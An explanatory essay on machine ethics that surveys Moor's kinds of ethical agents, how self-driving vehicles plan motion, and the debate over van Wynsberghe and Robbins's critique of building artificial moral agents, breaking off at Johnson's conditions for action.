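# Objections to machine ethics research, and the argument that self-driving vehicles make ethical choices whether or not anyone programs them to

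## What is machine ethics, and how did self-driving vehicles come into it?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, or reason about ethics themselves. It belongs partly to philosophy and partly to computer science. Computer ethics, an older field, is about what people may do with their computers. In *Machine Ethics*, an essay collection they edited in 2011, Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, distinguish the two fields by who is responsible for good conduct. While a machine is only a tool, its user is responsible. But a machine that works for long stretches without human guidance has no user directing it, and a person who supervised its every move would lose the benefit of having it. The Andersons compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which someone has to steer around the room, with a Roomba, which moves around by itself.

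The field also differs from the professional ethics of engineers, though this distinction is less clear. Designers build values into their products, often without noticing, and one remedy is to make them aware of it. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, welcomed that remedy but thought it insufficient. Hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, different companies supply its parts, and perhaps nobody can foresee how the whole will behave in a new situation. They concluded that such machines need some ability to assess for themselves whether an option is ethically acceptable.

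The choices at issue are often small. The Andersons describe a demonstration video in which a simple mobile robot gives a patient reminders. It asks whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of the pills. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the patient knows this. Nobody gets hurt, but the Andersons criticize the robot's paternalism and the intrusion on the patient's privacy.

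### How the field began

The name "machine ethics" goes back to M. Mitchell Waldrop's 1987 *AI Magazine* article, *A Question of Responsibility*. Waldrop opened with Isaac Asimov, who in 1940 began writing stories about robots with three laws imprinted in their artificial brains. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two. Waldrop went on to argue that intelligent machines would embody values and assumptions whether or not their programmers meant them to, a claim that writers on self-driving vehicles later relied on heavily. He concluded that people ought to think about those values explicitly.

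Organised research came much later. In 2004 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at an AI workshop in San Jose. In *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), an interview by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson recalled that most people at the time thought the idea was science fiction. At first the project aimed only to give evidence that even half-developed autonomous systems behave in ways that raise ethical concern, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a system does.

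The AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. In their report on the meeting, *The status of machine ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) describe computer scientists and philosophers trying to clarify what the new field was and how one might make an ethical machine. Among the contributions, Allen and colleagues list a program that learned to apply duties about informed consent, an attempt to mechanise the formal logic of obligation, a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) for evaluating ethical decisions, and a tool for analysing rules through past cases.

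In machine ethics, an artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without a human deciding in the moment. Colin Allen used the phrase in the title of a paper in 2000, and he and Wendell Wallach made it familiar with their book *Moral Machines* (2009). According to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*, such a machine has to take in information from its surroundings, reach ethical judgements without live human input, and act on them in complex situations that are new to it. Objections to machine ethics are about as old as the field, and one of the five parts of the Andersons' 2011 collection dealt with doubts about the whole enterprise.

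### Moor's four kinds of machine

Much of the later argument depends on how much ethics a machine must contain before anyone should call it ethical. The philosopher James Moor distinguished four cases in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), which restated a scheme he had published in 2006.

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation helps or harms people, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design but does not represent any ethical principle. The usual example is a cash machine that pays out the right sum. Its designers made sure it would not cheat, but nothing in its program represents honesty.

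An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles or values and uses them to choose what to do. Moor compared it to a chess program, which represents the position on the board and the legal moves, then calculates a good one. He still thought such machines futuristic in 2009, and there is no everyday example as clear as the cash machine. A research program called MedEthEx, which weighs a health-care worker's duties in a particular case, comes close, though it only gives advice. Moor's last kind, the full ethical agent, makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning that its mental states are about things in the world. A normal adult human is an example.

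Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full agents were out of reach for now and he thought that to stop at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". Susan Leigh Anderson also favours explicit agents, because she thinks people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behaviour by a principle they can understand, and it can't do that unless it has the principle in some form. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for explicit and full agents, arguing that nobody objects to safe and reliable design.

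Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the line between implicit and explicit may in some cases be a matter of degree. Formosa and Ryan give a clear example of each. A kettle with a circuit-breaker that cuts the power when it draws too much current is implicit. A vehicle would be explicit if, in an unavoidable crash, it counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved towards the smaller number because its software contained the principle that maximising total happiness is right. They think engineers could already build a crude version of this vehicle, and leave open at that point whether anyone should. Real driving software falls somewhere between these two examples, which is one reason people can disagree about whether the same vehicle has any ethics in it.

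### Three ways to build an explicit agent

Designers who work top-down begin with a moral theory and write it into the program. The clearest early example is Jeremy, a piece of software named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who held that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. For each action open to the user, Jeremy worked out the sum

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

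over everyone affected, with displeasure as a negative number, and recommended the action with the highest total. Suppose that an action has an even chance of giving one person strong pleasure (+2) for a day and an even chance of giving another mild displeasure (−1) for three days. The first term is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, the second is −1 × 3 × 0.5 = −1.5, and the action scores −0.5, so doing nothing would be better.

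A top-down design can also consist of rules, such as Asimov's laws. The problem is that a machine may apply them too literally. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) imagines a vehicle that fails to brake before a collision because braking would give its occupants whiplash, and Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human being.

Bottom-up designers train a neural network on many concrete cases instead of writing down a theory. Experts or a large number of ordinary people judge each case, and the network learns to generalise from those judgements, much as it would learn to recognise cats. This suits ethics because people judge cases more confidently than they state principles, but it makes the reasons for any particular verdict hard to recover. In their 2021 interview, the Andersons sharply criticised opaque systems trained on data that nobody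 has vetted, and doubted that anyone could guarantee such systems would behave ethically.

Hybrid designs have a system learn within a set of principles, and Wallach and Allen considered them the most promising. One example, MedEthEx, takes its duties from a standard textbook of biomedical ethics and learns how to weigh them from expert judgements on test cases. Another is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's design for autonomous weapons, in which the laws of war constrain what the weapon may do. A second module, the "ethical adaptor", can revise these constraints after the event, but only to make them stricter.

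### How a self-driving vehicle drives

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving for at least part of a trip. In the classic design, the software repeats four steps many times a second.

The vehicle first perceives its surroundings. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feed a program that estimates what each nearby object is, where it is and how fast it is moving. These estimates are uncertain, and the program may mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian. Next it predicts where each object will probably be over the coming seconds. Then it plans the vehicle's own movement, and finally it sends commands to the steering, motor and brakes to carry out the plan. By the time the vehicle has moved a metre or two, the sensors have delivered new data and the cycle starts again.

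Planning is the step that matters most for ethics. The part of the software that chooses the path and speed is the motion planner. A common method is to generate a large number of possible paths, discard those that break a hard limit (leaving the road, say), and score the remainder with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties. In a much simplified form:

cost = (a × closeness to others) + (b × delay) + (c × harsh braking)

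The letters a, b and c are weights, and the planner selects the path with the lowest total. Suppose a parked van blocks half the lane. Pulling out around it scores 4 for closeness, 1 for delay and 0 for braking, while stopping behind it scores 0, 6 and 2. With every weight at 1, pulling out totals 5 and stopping totals 8, so the vehicle pulls out. If an engineer raises the weight on closeness to 3, pulling out totals 13 and the vehicle waits. Engineers may set these weights by hand or fit them to recordings of human driving. Some newer vehicles merge most or all of the steps in an end-to-end driving model, a neural network trained to turn sensor input into driving with few or no hand-written rules.

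Whether a human is there to take over from the software depends on the level of automation. Most of the industry rates this on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | Who drives | What the human has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | The human, at most with help in either steering or speed | Drive |
| 2 | The software steers and controls speed, under supervision | Watch the road constantly and step in without notice |
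| 3 | The software, in set conditions | Take over when the system signals |
| 4 | The software, within a set area or set conditions | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | The software, everywhere | Nothing |

A human remains in charge up to level 2 and serves as a backup at level 3. Goodall used an older American government scale, on which levels 2 and 3 meant much the same, and he doubted that the backup would work. He cites a test-track experiment with lane-keeping cars in which a quarter of the participants read while the automation was on, even with a researcher present. He also notes that highway designers allow a driver 200 to 400 metres, or about 7 to 14 seconds, to perceive and react to something unusual at 100 km/h. An emergency may leave far less time, and then the software will still be driving when the decision has to be made. The track was empty, so the experiment is weak evidence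 about behaviour in traffic, but the reaction-time figures do not depend on it.

### From trolleys to cars

Ethical puzzles about steering are older than machine ethics. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the best-known one, the trolley problem, in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. The question is whether its driver should steer it onto another track, where it will kill one person.

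In later versions, a bystander at a switch makes the choice, or someone has to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. People's answers change between versions, even though the number of people who would die or be saved stays the same. Philosophers use "trolley case" for all scenarios of this kind, in which every available action harms someone and the outcomes are known in advance.

Machine ethics researchers began by applying the puzzle to real trains. Allen and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that driverless trains were common at airports and were spreading to the metros of Paris and Copenhagen. They asked how a computer should steer an out-of-control train with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, though they admitted that the trains of the day were "ethically oblivious". Meanwhile, in 2005, robotic cars had completed a 132-mile desert course set by DARPA,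 the research agency of the US military, and Moor soon cited such cars as evidence that robots could operate outside well-defined settings. A car encounters more people than a train does and can turn at almost any moment. By 2014, when Goodall published his chapter, Google had a self-driving programme, and a magazine profile of its team described engineers wondering what the car should do if a cat, a deer or a child ran into the road.

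Critics have since raised doubts about two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether it is worth trying to build artificial moral agents of any kind. The ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the reasons given for doing so fail under scrutiny, and Formosa and Ryan wrote their paper largely in reply. The second, narrower question is whether self-driving vehicles need ethics at all, or only good engineering. A person can agree with the critics on one question and not the other. For example, someone who wants no machine ever to reason about right and wrong may still think that the weights in a car's cost function raise moral questions for the people who set them. It is also possible to welcome an ethical adviser in hospitals and believe that a car needs only sound brakes and the highway code.

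Goodall's chapter belongs to the narrower dispute. He argued mainly that driving always distributes risk among people, so a vehicle's software makes ethical choices whatever its designers intend, and he defended the need for research against nine criticisms. Five are predictions that automated vehicles will hardly ever crash, that crashes involving hard moral choices will be rarer still, that the vehicle will seldom be to blame, that it will never hit another automated vehicle, and that a human will be available to take over. Three others are that human drivers rarely make ethical decisions either, that obeying the law is enough, and that the vehicle should simply minimise damage. The ninth, which Goodall thought perhaps the strongest, is that the overall benefits of automation outweigh any risk from an unethical vehicle, so research that delays automation results in deaths that could have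 been prevented.

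## Is there good reason to build machines that reason about right and wrong?

Early critics of machine ethics mostly offered arguments against it. Some wanted responsibility to stay with human beings, and others doubted that people would ever agree on an ethical theory to put into a machine. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018; print version 2019) instead examines the reasons machine ethicists had given for building artificial moral agents and argues that none of them is good enough. If that is right, critics don't need to prove that such machines are impossible or dangerous, because the people who want to build them have not yet justified doing so.

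Their objection covers only robots whose moral reasoning goes beyond safety and security, so in Moor's terms they accept implicit ethical agents and question explicit ones.

The paper announces six reasons but discusses seven, and its conclusion omits the prevention of harm from the list. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the reasons sound convincing partly because machine ethicists combine them into one argument, that robots are inevitable and could hurt people, so robots should be moral.

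Two long replies followed. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), eight authors answer separately, except for the Andersons, who answer jointly. The eight often contradict one another and agree mainly that the research is worth doing. Formosa and Ryan wrote a single defence, in which they conclude that some machines should become artificial moral agents in some settings.

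### Are such machines inevitable?

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Robots will enter hospitals, care homes and armies, where decisions matter morally, and on this view they will need moral reasoning to work there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first object that nobody has settled which settings count as morally important. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz includes any everyday situation in which a machine could hurt someone by acting or failing to act. That includes work by industrial robots, some of which have killed people. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, it also includes the use of any television, fridge or kettle with an internet connection. Nearly every household appliance would then need moral reasoning, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider untenable.

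They also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home works with frail people and could hurt one of them. Its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this distinction to construct a dilemma about any machine in a hospital. If people delegate a moral role to the machine, the machine ethicist has to show that both the machine's presence in the hospital and the delegation were inevitable. They see no evidence for that, and their counterexample is Corti, a program that monitors emergency phone calls. Corti compares the caller's breathing and speech with patterns associated with heart attacks and passes the result to the operator. Lives depend on the call, but the operator still makes the decision and bears all the responsibility for it. If people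 do not delegate a moral role to the machine, it is in the same position as the hospital's microwaves and coffee machines, and machine ethics has nothing to add.

Formosa and Ryan accept that an appliance such as a toaster can burn someone and still needs only to be safe. They think this shows only that some machines capable of harm shouldn't be moral agents, which leaves open whether others should be. They also concede that the inevitability of something is no reason in favour of it, and is at most a reason not to bother opposing it.

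The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors, argues that Corti is a poor test because it is not autonomous. Its purpose is to get help to people, and it cannot do that without a human operator. He says that if a job takes moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who hands the whole job to a machine hands over the moral part too. An emergency service with no human operators would therefore have to be an artificial moral agent. Another co-author, Alejandro Rosas, disagrees. He thinks that once Corti could judge the facts as reliably as a person, it could send an ambulance by itself without ethical reasoning, because designers can work out the few moral rules for such a narrow job beforehand. In his view, machines will need ethical reasoning only when they can learn about any subject and move around freely.

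Fully automating a job hands the machine whatever moral decisions the job involves, so van Wynsberghe and Robbins are wrong to treat the moral role as optional. But a machine can carry out that role by following rules that someone else reasoned out.

Hardly anyone defends the inevitability claim in the form that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attack. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who has built experimental ethical robots, agrees with them that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. He wrote that the only ones in existence in 2019 were a handful of laboratory prototypes. The Andersons would keep a human in charge wherever the ethics is unsettled. They foresaw the inevitable development of autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and they conclude that the need for machine ethics is inevitable too. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, likewise expects the need to come from a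 worldwide shortage of carers. The philosopher Erica Neely is closest to the original claim. She thinks people tend to create things first and ask later whether they should have, and finds it implausible that they will stop somewhere between a toaster and a true artificial intelligence. She may be right, but her prediction about human behaviour doesn't give anyone a reason to help bring it about.

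*Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reopened the question and concluded that the outcome depends on regulation and on what societies will accept. They think the need is growing, and mention software that helps nurses judge how urgently patients need care and COMPAS, a program that supports judges' decisions. But both advise a professional who then decides, so they resemble Corti and fit the critics' argument at least as well. The claim that remains is that if people automate a job that involves moral judgement, someone has to deal with the moral side of it, either in the design or by having the machine reason.

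### Would safe machines be enough?

Scheutz also claimed that only morally competent robots can minimize harm to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers have long made dangerous things safe without giving them morals. A lawn mower has a guard over its blades, a lift door has a sensor, and a cooker has a light that shows when the hob is hot. People also keep dangerous tools out of certain places, such as chainsaws out of daycare centres. In their view, a robot designed not to hurt people should be called safe rather than morally competent.

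Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think the word "moral" is harmful here because it misleads people. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called it a linguistic "trojan horse" because it brings in many human concepts that have nothing to do with how a computer works. A buyer who hears that her robot is moral may come to believe that it cares about her, which helps sales but deceives her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore ask machine ethicists to explain what makes a machine moral beyond being safe, or stop using the word.

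Neely answers the worry about deception by pointing out that none of the main ethical theories requires an agent to have feelings, so a philosopher who calls a machine moral is not claiming that it has them. That is true of philosophers, but the worry was that customers would be misled. Formosa and Ryan themselves cite research suggesting that people treat even very basic social robots more as persons than as things, so the risk is real, though it probably does not depend much on whether the robots are called moral. The Andersons share the concern and think it is wrong to lead children or frail people to believe that a robot has feelings for them.

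The demand to distinguish safe robots from moral ones is easier to meet. Fossa points out that van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics cannot be reduced to safety. If so, a robot can be safe without being moral, and "safe robot" is the wrong name for a machine that must also respect other values. He imagines a gravely ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot operates safely, but many people would say that it wrongs her. The Andersons give an example of the reverse, in which a robot looking after a small child may be right to push him over, hurting him a little, to keep him from running in front of a speeding car.

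Formosa and Ryan turned such cases into a general test, naming three conditions under which safety may not be enough. In the first, harm will occur if the machine does nothing. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm would not pull a drowning person out of a river. In the second, the machine has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would if it had too little medicine for everyone. In the third, safety conflicts with a different value. A patient may refuse her medicine, and a robot with no aim except safety would keep trying to make her take it. The Andersons' program EthEl, by contrast, weighs the likely harm against respect for the patient's choice. Formosa and Ryan add that a machine in one of these situations needs moral judgement of its own only if leaving the judgement to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This rules out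 Corti, and much hospital work in which a nurse or doctor is close at hand.

The three conditions establish that designers must aim at more than safety, but it is less clear whether the machine itself has to reason about those further aims. A robot lifeguard that pulls out anyone who falls in would satisfy the first condition without any ethical reasoning. In one of Winfield's experiments, a virtual guard robot tried to keep other figures from falling into a hole and could not always save them all. Keith Miller and colleagues criticised the experiment, remarking that a more capable robot would have helped but a more ethical one would not. Formosa and Ryan reply that however capable a robot is, it will sometimes have to choose whom to save. They are right, but the robot could choose by a fixed rule, such as going to the nearest person first. Rosas recommends much the same for vehicles, which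 in a trolley case would do what the law requires and reason only about the facts. With such a rule, a person has chosen the moral content and the machine remains an implicit agent.

Fixed rules work less well under the third condition. It is easy to forbid a robot to force medicine on anyone, but much harder to decide in advance, for every patient and every dose, whether it should remind the patient again, tell her doctor or leave her alone. The Andersons' elder-care robot has to continually weigh many duties, including respecting the patient's choices, following the doctor's instructions, avoiding harm, watching for signs that she is incapacitated and keeping its own battery charged. Nobody could write out an answer for every combination, so there is a case for a machine that weighs these duties itself.

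Such a machine can still put safety first. Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that stops whenever its sensors detect something close ahead. Within that limit, it may let an impatient user control the steering and speed because independence matters to her, but it takes control back if she is about to hit someone. Preventing harm holds up best of the reasons on the list, though the part that holds up is mostly a reason to respect people's other interests. This reason applies only to machines that have to balance several values in varied situations with no human available in time.

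### Complexity and public trust

Allen, Wallach and Smit argued that nobody can foresee everything a complex machine will do, so the machine needs some ethical judgement of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where people use such machines. Their example is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its designers cannot predict its next move, but it only plays Go, so nobody is in danger.

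Confining a machine to a closed setting works for AlphaGo, though Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, expects shareholders and curiosity to push its successors into uses well beyond board games. A self-driving vehicle is useful only if it can go among people. Robbins later developed the idea of confinement under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it doesn't have to avoid hitting people. For vehicles, the box would be a zone with special signs and markings, closed to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Formosa and Ryan, discussing Robbins's version, accept that this would make the engineering simpler, but they point out that it would leave everyone outside the zones with human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, they add, one vehicle could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in.

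Restriction has limits, but the argument from complexity also has a weakness. If engineers cannot foresee what a robot will do, they may not be able to foresee what its moral reasoning will lead it to do either. The Andersons answer that in their designs an ethical principle, learned from cases on which ethicists agree, drives everything the machine does, and that ideally this ensures ethical behaviour even in unforeseen situations. The qualification "ideally" matters because a sound principle still gives bad results if the machine misreads the situation. Winfield rejects the argument from complexity altogether. He points out that every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world around it is, so complexity gives no special reason to add ethics. If artificial moral agents ever became practical, he would want tougher testing for them than for other robots.

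Human beings are unpredictable too, but people still trust them with moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that society locks up those who do serious harm, and that most people can assume a stranger means them no harm. Neely sees a double standard in this. Society restricts only the individuals who have broken its rules, so she asks why one should assume the worst of machines in general. One possible answer is that people have long experience of each other and very little of machines that make moral choices.

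Another argument for artificial moral agents is that they would calm public fears of robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins separate acceptance from acceptability. Many people accept apps that track their location, but that does not make the tracking acceptable. They also ask what the public is supposed to trust. Some philosophers hold that one can only rely on an object, because people feel betrayed when their trust is broken, and nobody feels betrayed by an object. Trust in the algorithm would require its makers to open it to scrutiny, trust in the designers would require a code of conduct, and trust in the development process would require standards and certificates. None of these measures requires the robot to have morals. The critics also see a contradiction between this argument and the previous one, because machine ethicists first call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust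 them.

The alleged contradiction is not serious. Supporters of the argument from complexity see unpredictability as a problem and moral reasoning as the cure, so they can consistently hope that people will trust machines once the machines can reason morally. Rosas makes roughly this reply, and Neely adds that people trust each other without being perfectly consistent or transparent. But the main objection stands, and the defenders largely accept it. Formosa and Ryan think that people can trust machines, in the sense of finding them predictable and in the sense of understanding the values they act on, but admit that moral reasoning could lower trust as easily as raise it. A simple bomb explodes when dropped, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not if it detects a child nearby. A care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good. They conclude that trust is not a reason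 for or against artificial moral agents in general.

Winfield is sceptical too, because nobody has run the field trials that would test the claim. He would rather have a robot that can explain itself. An elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she fell, and get an answer in plain language. If it then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it, though Winfield doubts that its ethical behaviour would have much to do with her trust.

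### Preventing misuse

In the film *Robot & Frank* (2012), a retired burglar talks his robot into helping him steal again. Some argue that a robot with moral judgement could refuse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that such a robot restricts its owner's freedom, and that the right answer is often unclear. They imagine a couple who have been drinking at home. The man becomes violent and the woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and it will not start. Driving drunk is dangerous, but staying may be worse. In a milder example, an elderly person asks a robot to fetch a fourth glass of wine. By fetching it, the robot could be contributing to poor health or simply doing as it was asked.

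Formosa and Ryan think both examples count in favour of moral machines. A car with an ordinary breathalyser lock also leaves the woman stranded, and they see no moral advantage in a lock that cannot take her situation into account. They say a human relative would normally fetch the wine, since adults may make unhealthy choices, and a robot could take that into account too. They are right that the dilemma exists however simple the lock is, but a cleverer device would not necessarily do better. It would have to recognise that the woman was in danger without simply taking her word for it, or any drunk driver could start the engine with a story. Poulsen supports explicit agents elsewhere but would not put one in a breathalyser, where a wrong decision either way could kill someone.

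Defenders of the field disagree about whether the robot should bring the wine. The Andersons see a conflict between respecting the patient's choice and preventing harm. If the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, because it may be a sign of depression or interfere with medication, the robot should contact the doctor instead of bringing the glass. Neely says the answer depends on what the robot is for. If its owner uses it as an extra pair of hands, it should fetch the wine, just as a grabbing stick picks up whatever its user reaches for. A care robot that the owner has accepted for the sake of better health should probably refuse. But patients may refuse treatment, and in palliative care another glass may do more good than harm, so she thinks a care robot could benefit from moral reasoning. She still calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building artificial moral agents,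 since a heavy object can kill someone if it falls from a window, and nobody concludes from this that all objects should be light.

Moral software can also make misuse worse. Winfield and a colleague showed that changing less than one line of code turned an ethical robot into a competitive or an aggressive one. The robot's ethical rules occupied only a few lines, so anyone who could edit them could reverse its behaviour. Any robot can be hacked, but Winfield considers ethical ones unusually vulnerable because the consequences are so dangerous. His result comes from one simple laboratory design, and a different architecture might be harder to subvert. Even so, misuse is one of the weakest reasons on the list for building moral machines. It justifies moral reasoning only where a machine already has to balance its user's wishes against her welfare, which is the third of Formosa and Ryan's conditions.

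### Better judgement and better understanding

Some machine ethicists have hoped for more than acceptable behaviour from machines. The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints but a robot could. The philosopher Eric Dietrich proposed that human beings, whom he considers genetically wired for immorality, should leave the planet to better machines. A robot would not get tired, take revenge or favour its relatives. Arkin argues that robot soldiers would not rape or pillage.

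Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise several objections. Calling a machine a better moral judge requires a standard of moral truth, and philosophers dispute whether moral truths exist and whether anyone could know them. If a machine produced a moral truth that no human had discovered, people would have to take it on faith. Consistency is a virtue only when the judgements are right. Emotions may be a necessary part of moral judgement, so a machine without them would judge worse. Even if machines did judge better, people who left moral judgement to them might lose the skill, and with it something that Aristotle and many later philosophers have considered part of a good human life.

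Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection by comparing a human driver with a computer. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill her, and hitting a child can only act on instinct. A computer might have time to take moral considerations into account, and it is better to do that before a life-and-death decision than not to. Formosa and Ryan say this requires no theory of moral truth. The considerations in the software do have to be reasonable, but people can agree on some of those without settling what morality ultimately is. Rosas makes a similar point about human rights. Few people would set them aside because of philosophical scepticism, so designers have something to start from. How far such agreement extends is a separate question, which concerns whether moral programming could succeed at all.

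The evidence on emotions is thinner. Formosa and Ryan suggest that people may need emotions to judge well, while machines might do so by other means. They mention work by Arkin and others on programming a functional equivalent of guilt. The Andersons prefer robots without emotions, because emotions so often lead people to behave badly, but insist that a robot must recognise the feelings of others. Neither suggestion shows that a machine without feelings would judge well.

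The defenders think the danger to human skill is manageable. Neely notes that owning a calculator does not stop her from doing arithmetic, and Poulsen points out that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories. These comparisons are a little too reassuring, because how much skill people lose depends on how much they hand over to machines. Formosa and Ryan take the danger more seriously and advise caution in care work, where moral skills matter most. They also suggest that machines could advise people on moral questions and leave the decisions to them.

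Winfield, who has built such machines, is the most skeptical of the claim that their judgement would be superior. His prototypes reason no better than people about morality, and he calls it a fallacy that a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than a human. Matching human reasoning would take something close to a full ethical agent, which he considers a very distant prospect. There is better support for the more modest claim that a machine could outperform people in a narrow task where they have no time to think, or where exhaustion and anger are known to affect them. Whether it could depends on the task, and nobody can establish it for artificial moral agents in general.

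Machine ethicists also say that trying to build such machines teaches people about morality. Gips hoped that programmers would uncover the assumptions hidden in ethical theories. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that human morality has little to do with ethical theories. Psychologists have found that emotion, evolutionary history and irrelevant features of the situation strongly influence people's judgements, so a program built on theory would reveal little about those judgements.

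This objection partly misses Gips's point, which was about the theories. Someone who tries to turn a theory into code may well find gaps in it, whatever psychologists say about ordinary people. Formosa and Ryan cite MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, which its creators, the Andersons, claim extracted from expert judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. The Andersons later built GenEth, a more general tool that helps to find such principles in other fields. A patient philosopher might have found the MedEthEx principle without a computer but, as Formosa and Ryan say, that doesn't mean anyone would have.

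Winfield's main reason for working in the field is that a robot that acts on simple ethical rules can serve as a scientific model. Researchers can build one to test ideas about what moral behaviour requires, such as an ability to predict the consequences of one's own and other people's actions. He admits that his experiments are very simple. His reason holds up fairly well against the critique, but it supports only research, not selling such robots, because a laboratory prototype is enough to test these ideas.

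### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude by recommending that policymakers and academics place a moratorium on the commercialisation of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills". This would let academics continue studying the subject while protecting the public from the products. They argue that since ethical reasoning adds no critical or unique function to a robot, the simplest way to avoid confusion about moral machines is not to make them.

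Winfield called the plea premature because commercial development had not started in 2019, but a moratorium can come before the product. His own position is close to the critics'. He doubts that it is wise to use explicit ethical agents in the real world, and would want public consultation first and strict regulation afterwards. Herzog (2021), in *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, is closer still. He sees no significant direct threat in research but argues against early practical and commercial use. One of his thought experiments concerns "moral replicas", copies of a person's moral attitudes that would help their owner deal with moral questions more efficiently. People who could not afford one would be at a disadvantage, and the range of arguments that people use might narrow. Herzog offers these conjectures about a future market as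 reasons for caution.

One can accept the whole critique and still oppose a moratorium, because weak reasons for making a product do not show that the law should forbid it. Shops sell many things that nobody has a good reason to make. A ban restricts both makers and customers, so its supporters need evidence of harm, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins set out to shift the burden of proof. If the harm is that the word "moral" misleads buyers, advertising rules would address it less restrictively. If the aim is to protect buyers who understand what they are getting, the ban is paternalistic and needs a further defence. If the problem is that a machine may face a dilemma it cannot resolve, the breathalyser lock already has that problem without any moral reasoning, and few people would outlaw it for that reason.

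The proposal is also ambiguous. In their conclusion, van Wynsberghe and Robbins target robots that are claimed to reason ethically, but in their abstract they say that the development of commercial artificial moral agents should stop. On the first reading, a company could sell the same machine as long as it made no claims about ethical reasoning. On the second, regulators would have to decide which software counts as moral reasoning, and the uncertain line between implicit and explicit agents would become a legal question.

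More recent papers have not settled the matter. Reiter and colleagues looked at ten published between 2017 and 2024 and classed one (by Formosa and Ryan) as openly in favour of artificial moral agents, two (including one by van Wynsberghe and Robbins) as against, and seven as neutral. The count is only a rough guide to opinion, because a single reviewer chose the papers by following citations from an initial search, left out technical work and user studies, and did not include the replies by Poulsen and his co-authors, all of whom defend the research.

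Reiter and colleagues suggest that artificial moral agents may be most suitable as tools that assist human ethical reasoning, while people make the final decision. This is close to what van Wynsberghe and Robbins admired in Corti, and it answers many of their worries about responsibility and lost skill. But it works only when someone has time to take the advice. Byford points out that some machines, including self-driving vehicles, often have to act faster than any person could deliberate. Fossa sees three options for such machines: forbid them, leave the moral side of their task unaddressed, or, as he prefers, build some moral sensitivity into them.

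## Can a machine act morally, and who is to blame when it does harm?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that nobody has a good reason to build an artificial moral agent. Other critics argue that building one is impossible because machines don't act in the sense that morality requires. Some also fear that people who regard machines as moral agents will stop holding designers and owners responsible.

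### What counts as acting

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, starts from an account of action that she finds in most moral philosophy. Behaviour is an action, and open to moral judgement, if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
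3. The agent's internal states cause this outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

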